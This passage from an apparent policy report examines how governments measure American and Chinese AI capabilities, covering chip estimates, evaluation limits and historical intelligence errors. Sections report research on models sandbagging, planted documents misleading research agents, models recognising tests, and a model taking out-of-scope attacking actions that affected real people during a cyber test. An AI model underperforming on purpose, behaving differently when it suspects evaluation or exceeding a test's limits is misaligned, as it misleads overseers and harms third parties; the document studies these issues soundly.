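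American companies and officials have their own motives. In November 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called China "nanoseconds behind America in AI" after failing to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips there (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*). In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he argued that the bans were helping Huawei. The controls had already led Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion of inventory (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*), and they mainly hurt Nvidia if China can manage without its chips.

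The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also stressed DeepSeek's strength, but argued that Nvidia's technical support had helped create it and that Washington should enforce the controls strictly. Huang and the committee want opposite policies, but both gain if China looks strong, so their agreement that it is strong is weak evidence. Other Americans gain if it looks weak. An official who defends the controls wants proof that they have held China back, and a laboratory selling shares wants its lead to look safe.

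### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

| Evidence | What a convincing fake requires | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Press claim | A statement | Later tests or accounts |
| Technical paper | Plausible text and invented or selected results | Other researchers fail to repeat the work |
| Procurement notice | A false entry on an official website | No award, delivery or payment follows |
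| Trade record | A false declaration, often with a shell company | The other country's records, or a search of the goods |
| Construction | Land, a building, cooling equipment and a power line | No heat, power use or staff |
| Strong test result | The questions in advance, or a better model answering in secret | Unpublished questions, or a private test of the weights |
| Weak test result | Some wrong answers | Further training of the model |

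Besides costing money, deception can harm the rival state. A false procurement notice may mislead its own suppliers, and a laboratory that publishes invented results risks its reputation with customers and recruits.

Physical evidence can be cheaper to fake than it looks. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to pass the manufacturer's audit, after the real ones had gone to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two men later used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers before a U.S. government inspection. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, who is among those charged, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). A real server with eight H100s cost $400,000 in the appliance company's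 2024 order, while a replica needs little more than a case and some labels. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by trying to run a calculation on a few chosen at random.

Genuine equipment can mislead inspectors if someone moves it after the inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account in The Information that DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwells first went into data centres in countries where they were legal, passed inspection there, and were then taken apart and shipped to China.

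The easier a piece of evidence is to fake, the less it should change an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project, then finds a procurement notice that would appear 50% of the time if the project existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. The notice raises the probability to 53%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival without a project would plant such a notice. The notice would then appear 24% of the time without a project (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), and finding it would raise the probability only to 19%.

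### Models that do worse than they can

A developer can make a model look weaker far more easily than stronger. Making it look stronger means getting it to give correct answers that it can't work out for itself. It can look weaker just by giving some wrong answers, and analysts can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model could have given the right one. They can therefore treat a good result in a secure test as a fairly reliable minimum for the model's ability, but they can't treat a poor result as a maximum.

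Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried to detect it with a method that psychologists use to catch people faking an impairment. Someone who knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On 100 such questions, guessing produces ten or fewer correct answers only about once in 7,000 tries, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told the small models in the study to do badly, the models didn't produce such low scores. They tended to choose options by their position in the list.

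*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest staged by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed in tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. It then gave the models further training, which restored the full performance of both underperformers. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. The contest was too small to give reliable error rates.

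For an intelligence agency, recovering a model's full ability matters more than proving that somebody hid it. CAISI can try to recover it by training an open-weight Chinese model further on its own machines, but it can't do that with a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Good customer reviews don't rule out sandbagging, because a developer could weaken a model's hacking skills and leave the rest alone. A developer that wants to look weak could more simply release an older model.

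### Planted documents

Language models make false papers and notices easier to write, and planted documents can also fool the models themselves. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks to AI agents that search for sources and write reports, and added misleading documents to the material the agents could find. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when one document was planted, across six combinations of software and model, compared with none when no document was planted. Planting more documents made little difference. Text in the style of a scientific paper misled the agents 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for text in the style of a social media post.

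Zhu and colleagues kept only false documents that five models had all judged misleading when they examined them separately, yet agents running on three of those models accepted the content during a long task. In one of the systems, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion. Instructions to verify sources, combined with a second agent that checked the finished report, lowered that to between 15% and 62%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, which may explain why it sometimes let the false conclusion through.

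The experiment skipped the step of getting the document in front of the agent, which a real deceiver would have to manage. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, found that only 21 of 416 answers (5%) repeated the false Kremlin claims on which the researchers had based their questions. Links to Pravda, a network of Kremlin-linked websites, appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. But a rival's secret AI project is that kind of subject, with few good sources to contradict a planted one.

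Propaganda can also reach a model during training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from Pravda, and from an operation close to the Chinese government, in a public web archive that many developers use as training data. This doesn't show that models repeat the material as fact, but planted text could add to the mistakes that different models share.

### A model of detection and concealment

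AI helps both those who hide a programme and those who look for it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this contest for secret nuclear weapons programmes:

concealer's advantage = concealment − detection.

Concealment starts at 20 points and detection at 50. Concealment grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI keeps improving. Detection rises in jumps, because governments tend to upgrade their monitoring after a crisis. As concealment overtakes detection, the chance of discovering a programme falls from near certainty towards a floor of 10%.

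Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, so a rough approximation reproduces their basic results:

undetected attempts = 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which concealment leads.

In the slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years. Over the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17, which gives a 16% chance of at least one. The table shows that chance for each scenario. Ordinary upgrades add 5 points to detection in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, while large ones add 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6. The last two columns show the chance if up to four times as many attempts occur once hiding has become easy.

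| Initial doubling time of concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large upgrades work very well against slow growth, but against the fastest growth, concealment takes the lead only about four months later than it would without them.

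Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic and "not intended as a predictive tool". Its points don't measure anything physical. They chose the steepness of the detection curve to match a target of about 90% for international nuclear inspections, but at their own starting values the formula gives more than 99.9%. It falls to 90% only when detection's lead shrinks to about five points. For the rate of attempts, they assume ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme.

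Those numbers have no counterpart in AI. No treaty bans frontier models or provides for inspections to find them, and several developers operate openly in China, so analysts have to estimate how good its best model is rather than whether a programme exists. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few people have a lawful reason to make, while AI chips have many ordinary uses. The lesson about timing is more likely to apply to AI. If concealment improves quickly, an agency gains little from better tools that arrive after its old ones have stopped working.

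### Keeping a false story consistent

A false story has to agree with everything else analysts can see. To fake a cluster of 100,000 chips, a rival would need matching purchases, electricity use, waste heat, engineers and spending. If it had an independent 50% chance of faking each of these convincingly, it would succeed at all five about 3% of the time. In the Supermicro case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded the men preparing the replicas, and the defendants' messages discussed where in China to send the real servers.

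This protection is much weaker when one organisation controls several of the sources. A government that runs the customs service and the electricity grid and supervises the press can make the evidence from all three agree, and the analysts then have one source that looks like three. The analysts can also discover a deception too late, because it may only have to last until an inspector leaves or an exporter ships the chips.

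Checking evidence for consistency also does little against concealment, because a laboratory can hide a better training method without making any false claim that other evidence could contradict. Analysts are therefore more likely to catch a rival exaggerating its hardware than hiding its best methods and models, for which they may have only one informant or none. If they expect deception, they may also dismiss that informant's true report as a plant.

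Secret sources help, because a rival can't prepare false evidence for a sensor it doesn't know about. Public methods lose some of their value as rivals learn them. A rival that reads how Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its cooling fans learns what to hide, or how many spare fans to install to inflate the estimate.

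## Can governments measure the AI in their own laboratories?

Any estimate of a country's lead combines the errors from measuring its own laboratories and its rival's. Suppose American officials' estimate of their own best model is typically off by 2 months of progress, and their estimate of China's best model by 4 months. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is

√(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 months.

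The gap is therefore less certain than either country's position. Halving the error on the Chinese side would reduce the error in the gap to 2.8 months, while doing the same on the American side would reduce it only to 4.1 months. On these numbers, better intelligence about China would help more than better tests at home, but the tests are much cheaper because American officials can ask a laboratory for its model.

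Errors that affect both measurements partly cancel. If a test makes both countries' models look two months more advanced than they are, the gap between them is still right. When the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the gap is √(2² + 4² − 2ρ × 2 × 4), or about 3.5 months if ρ is 0.5. This is a good reason to give both countries' models the same tests under the same conditions, though the conditions are seldom identical. For example, American developers can help testers set up their models, but Chinese developers usually don't, which could exaggerate the American lead.

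### What CAISI and the British institute can test

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its published work carries the old name. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the developers that let it test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

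Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Most of the leading models it tests come from American companies, so Britain is largely measuring AI built in an allied country.

Testers usually get access shortly before a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates. But METR, one of those assessors, had relatively little time with o3 and expected more work to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

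The version that testers see may also differ from the one that customers get. In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. The British government therefore had a good measurement of the model's hacking ability but a poor one of how much of that ability the public could use.

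An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave the US government another way to measure American developers' models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The law firm K&L Gates notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

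Outsiders can't judge how good these tests are. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not disclose its text, measures or starting date, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the agency's work.

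### Models that never leave the laboratory

The executive order counts its 30 days back from a release, so the count has no starting point if a developer keeps a model for its own research. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST does not say how soon after training it received them, or whether their developers intended to sell them. When OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining was improving about seven times faster than before, the faster pace had already lasted nine months. It is not publicly known whether any American official had seen the figures earlier.

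METR has tried a method that doesn't depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. A government could do the same to track progress between releases as well as at them.

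### Voluntary access and legal duties

Voluntary access can end at short notice. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to give UK AISI new models before release, because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

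Four laws create duties that a company can't simply drop.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; summarise the risks of internal use for the state | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No routine testing by the state |
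| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission of the largest models; evaluate them; report serious incidents | The Commission can demand access and run its own tests |

California's law comes closest to covering internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the developer writes the assessment and doesn't have to compare its model with a rival's.

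The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four authorities, because it can obtain a model and test it. But these powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The powers probably would not cover a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own research.

A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk, though it can also designate models below that level. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with less compute than either threshold, so an American developer with equally efficient methods could build a model of that quality without reaching them.

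These laws are about safety, and a company could comply with all of them without telling the federal government how good its best model is. An incident report might reveal a surprising ability, but only after something had gone wrong. Voluntary testing produces better measurements, but it will continue only as long as the companies and the White House want it to.

### Beijing's view of Chinese laboratories

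China's government has broad legal powers over its AI companies, but there is little public evidence of how well it measures their models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Regulators can also ask companies to explain their training data and algorithms. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, largely on politically sensitive questions. Officials can learn little about a model's capabilities, such as hacking, from its answers about topics like Tiananmen Square.

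The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, but Beijing has other ways to learn about them. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and state funds own shares in many AI companies. A ministry could therefore ask DeepSeek for an unreleased model's test scores and probably get them. No public source shows how often ministries ask, or whether they have testers who could check the answers.

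### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

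In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears directly on how fast an American lead might grow. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

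That is a reasonable motive, since Chinese analysts can read METR's reports too. But the missing evidence makes the public version a poor substitute for government access, and an official who wants that evidence has to ask Anthropic for it. Even the full evidence did not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant as a whole. A government's estimate of its own side's AI would therefore still have some error even if its officials could read all of a lab's files.

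### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation is difficult even when the developer cooperates. The software around a model, which lets it use tools and keep track of a long task, remains key to how well the best systems perform, as the trade association techUK noted in its account of UK AISI's trends report.

Suppose testers get a model to solve 40% of a set of tasks, while its developer, with better software and more attempts, gets it to solve 60%. The developer's odds of success are 2.25 times the testers', a difference of about 150 points on the scale that CAISI uses to compare models. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the testers would judge the model to be two to three months less advanced than it is. If they underestimated Chinese models in the same way, most of the error would cancel out in their estimate of the gap between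 American and Chinese models.

Safety precautions can also affect test results. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default. This is safer, but a model may do worse in a test without internet access than it would in a real attack.

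### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops measuring progress when the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-5.5, for example, scored at least 96% on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as about 90%. It could also be 99%. Those two rates are about 440 points apart on CAISI's scale, which is nearly as large as the measured difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

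Harder tests are expensive. If a test had 50 tasks that would each take an expert a month, paying one expert to attempt each task at $100 an hour would cost $800,000 before anyone had tested a model. Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that the platform will grade models on exclusive data. This should make it harder for developers to train on the questions.

### Models that recognise a test

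In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 had considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. They are less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

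The finding matters less for capability tests. A student who knows they are taking an exam can still show how much mathematics they know. Considering that a task might be a test is also different from being sure of it or acting on it. The 96% figure would also need a comparison with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 considered the same possibility during 90% of its real work, for example, this would hardly help it distinguish tests from real work.

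A model could deliberately do badly on a test if, for example, it predicted that a high score in hacking would lead to restrictions. It would first have to detect that it was being tested, and testers can no longer assume that models can't do this. That makes checks such as further training more important.

Mythos 5's behaviour in July shows that a model may also attack, rather than hold back, when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the incident in which the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, gave invalid grounds for thinking so, and attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. If thinking it is in a simulation makes a model more willing to attack, a test could show its full hacking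 ability even if it suspects one. But its written reasoning would then be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

### How far behind are governments?

CAISI's budget and leadership turnover are strong evidence for the view that governments lag far behind their laboratories. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, although it may spend the money over several years.

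ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff now report informally to the White House. The centre did, however, publish an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. Unpublished tests can still inform officials, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence.

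There is also good evidence that governments' capacity is growing. Five years ago no government had a team that tested frontier models before release, and the American and British teams have now examined dozens. In July 2026 the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Officials with that much influence over a company's sales can get answers to most questions, but only if someone in government knows what to ask.

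The two views are mostly about different stages of a model's development. The American and British governments can measure a finished model fairly well when its developer hands it over with enough time. They are much less able to follow earlier development, where they depend on what companies choose to tell them. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told senior American officials before releasing its first reasoning model in 2024 that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. OpenAI had estimated the length of its lead well, but neither it nor the officials had expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

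## How accurate have past estimates been?

Outsiders can check an estimate's accuracy only if the facts later become public through a leak, a company statement or captured records. This has seldom happened for AI, and the few disclosures rarely cover the same thing as the estimates.

### DeepSeek's chips

In November 2024 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Two months later Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis disagreed. It believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much weaker H20s, some of them perhaps still on order.

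A transcript that leaked in July 2026 gives a different account. It purports to record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talking to investors on 20 May. In the Chinese text hosted by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, Liang says the company has about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which arrived in the previous month or two. He calls the 2025 total relatively small.

DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an institution involved in the investment told a Chinese newspaper that the meeting took place and that the contents were credible. But software transcribed the recording, and the English version carries a warning that names and numbers may be wrong. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended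 its second funding round within days of the leak, which is indirect evidence that the leak was real. In the transcript, the host also asks investors not to pass on sensitive figures such as the number of cards.

Dividing 50,000 by 20,000 suggests that the estimates were 2.5 times too high, but the two numbers differ in date, chip type and ownership.

| Claim | Date it describes | Chips | H100e |
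|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | January 2025 | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s | 24,500 |
| Transcript, older chips only | About March 2026 | Less than half of 20,000 "H-equivalent" | Under 10,000 |
| Transcript, all chips | May 2026 | 20,000 "H-equivalent" | 20,000 |

If most of the 20,000 were new in May 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that spring. It presumably had no more than that in January 2025, unless it had since got rid of some. SemiAnalysis's estimate would then be at least 2.5 times too high, and Wang's at least five times. The 2.5 figure matches the crude comparison only by coincidence.

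The chip type is uncertain because the Chinese text doesn't specify which H chip. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* renders it as the H100, which is the natural reading, and an H800 or H200 has the same peak speed. If Liang meant H20s, the whole fleet would equal only 3,000 H100e. The word "equivalent" also suggests a mix of chip types. About 9,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would equal 20,000 H100e.

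Huawei's chips probably aren't in the total. The transcript mentions an allocation of about 16,000, but Liang expected Huawei's new systems to ship only in the second half of the year. He also counted four Huawei chips as one Nvidia chip. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found that ratio reasonable for running models, but put it at eight or ten to one for training the largest models, so a fleet's size in Nvidia equivalents depends on its intended use.

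The SemiAnalysis estimate could be much closer to correct than it appears, because it covered chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, whereas Liang was describing only DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, setting out a separate method for the compute a developer uses rather than owns. If High-Flyer had lent DeepSeek another 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, the estimate would have been only modestly too high.

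DeepSeek's own publications show that it had at least about 2,000 H800s. It trained V3 on 2,048 of them. In February 2025 it put the rental cost of the chips serving its users at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 an hour per chip, which implies about 1,800 H800s. The two groups may have overlapped, so the figures can't simply be added together.

The outside estimates were probably too high. But Liang was asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress how few he had.

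The transcript also allows a rough check on estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang thought the lag was 12 to 18 months, and that DeepSeek was trying to close it with a twentieth of the compute. CAISI had estimated a shorter lag of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though Chinese readers might have suspected CAISI of exaggerating the American lead. Liang's figure may be higher because he was allowing for unreleased American models, or for the time it would take to train a much larger model.

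### The compute behind Claude

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Anthropic had made a similar correction before. In 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of a new generation of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Anthropic then told him that the model did not belong to that group and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remark. The two statements are consistent. If H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, $30 million buys about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and 10²⁶ would cost about $185 million.

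Outsiders who don't know the cost must use other clues. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inferred the size of Claude Mythos from the memory of the chips that Anthropic was likely to use. The commenter guessed 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training such a model on 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did with LongCat, would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The total would stay under 10²⁶ only with fewer than about 21 trillion tokens. Mythos may be one of the exceptions to Kaplan's "most", so the guess could still be right. But a sensible inference from hardware can lead to an overestimate, because an analyst who assumes that a developer fills its chips' memory will tend to arrive at the largest model that fits.

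A ceiling of 10²⁶ also doesn't show how large the errors were. If an outsider had estimated 2 × 10²⁶ for a model, the true figure could be half that or a tenth. Developers and outside estimators may also count compute differently. A developer that trains a model on the outputs of a larger one can reasonably leave out the larger model's compute, while an estimator who wants to know how much compute the capability required would include it.

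The estimators have had little time to answer Kaplan, and none is publicly known to have replied in detail. But they had not claimed much precision. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) opened by warning that its estimates of developers' total compute were "more tentative" than its standard data. Those estimates cover research and serving customers as well as training, so Kaplan's statement doesn't contradict them.

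Kaplan is probably right about the direction of the error, because Anthropic has records that outsiders lack. But he is also involved in the debate over how to regulate AI, and a company whose strong models fall below a compute threshold has an interest in persuading governments to measure something else.

### What was public before R1

DeepSeek's R1 was the opposite kind of surprise in January 2025, because most outsiders had underestimated the company. Fortune (2025) described it at the time as relatively obscure, and its founder as almost unknown until the week before. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion.

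Almost everything needed to take DeepSeek seriously was in the open by then:

- In May 2023, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that Liang's fund had spent a billion yuan on a computer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s and meant to build large models. On computing power alone, the article noted, High-Flyer could have trained a ChatGPT of its own before the big technology companies could.
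- Liang gave the same outlet a second interview in 2024. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, these two were the only ones of note.
- In November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online.
- In late December it released V3, with a paper that disclosed how little computing the final training run had taken.

R1 had been available for a week, and the V3 paper for a month, before the share price fell. Spying could have added little, except perhaps R1's release date in advance.

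Some people had noticed DeepSeek before it released R1. ChinaTalk was already covering the company, and Patel was arguing about its chips two months before the release. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew attention to V3's small budget on the day it came out. Those who dismissed the company mostly knew the same facts but gave them less weight. One of Liang's business partners told the *Financial Times* that "we didn't take him seriously" when Liang described his plan for a cluster of 10,000 chips (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

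Identifying DeepSeek in advance was harder than it looks in hindsight. Dozens of Chinese companies were training language models in 2024, several with more money and better-known founders. An analyst who had raised the alarm about every promising one would have caught DeepSeek but been wrong about most of the others. Still, few companies both had 10,000 A100s and published original research, so DeepSeek deserved a closer look than it got in Washington.

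The low opinion of DeepSeek and the high estimates of chips and compute may both come from outdated assumptions about how much compute a given level of capability requires. Better methods keep changing that amount. An analyst whose assumptions are a year out of date will expect a mediocre model from a modest stock of chips. When the model turns out to be good, the same analyst will conclude that the developer must have had far more chips than it admitted. Many of those who found R1 hard to believe in January 2025 suggested that DeepSeek had a hidden stock of H100s, although the V3 paper described the methods that made those chips less necessary.

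### Serial numbers on German tanks

Counting a rival's hardware can work extremely well. During the Second World War, American and British economists estimated German output from the serial numbers on captured equipment. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies capture k of them at random, the highest number being m. The estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1.

If an army captures four tanks and the highest serial number is 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74 tanks in total. There are 56 unseen numbers below 60, and the four captured tanks divide them into four gaps that average 14. The gap above the highest number is probably about as long, so the total is about 60 + 14. With so few tanks the estimate is rough, and a 90% interval would run from 60 to about 125.

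After the war Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who had worked on the project, compared the results with German records.

| Month | Serial number estimate | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The figures are tanks built per month. Estimates from conventional intelligence (agents, prisoners and guesses about factory capacity) were four to eight times too high. Estimates from serial numbers were within 10% in two of the three months and 39% too high in the other.

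Serial numbers could in principle settle a present dispute. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while several outside estimates were near 800,000. If Huawei numbered its chips in order and made 800,000, three quarters would have numbers above 200,000, and three chips chosen at random would have a 98% chance of including at least one of those. But the method works only if outsiders can read the factory's numbering, and a company that knows about the method can scramble the numbers. It also wouldn't help much with smuggling. Serial numbers from Nvidia chips found in Shanghai would indicate how many chips Nvidia had made, which its accounts already suggest, but not how many had reached China.

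### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles were too high, as the conventional estimates of tanks had been. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the intelligence agencies forecast that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap" that this implied. In June 1961 the agencies still thought 50 to 100 launchers were in service. By September, with much better photographs from the new Corona satellites, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, when the true number was about four.

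The forecasts had started from how many missiles Soviet factories could build if Moscow gave missiles priority. But the first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, so the leadership deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for the highest numbers. Before the satellites, cameras had covered too little of the country for anyone to prove these estimates wrong.

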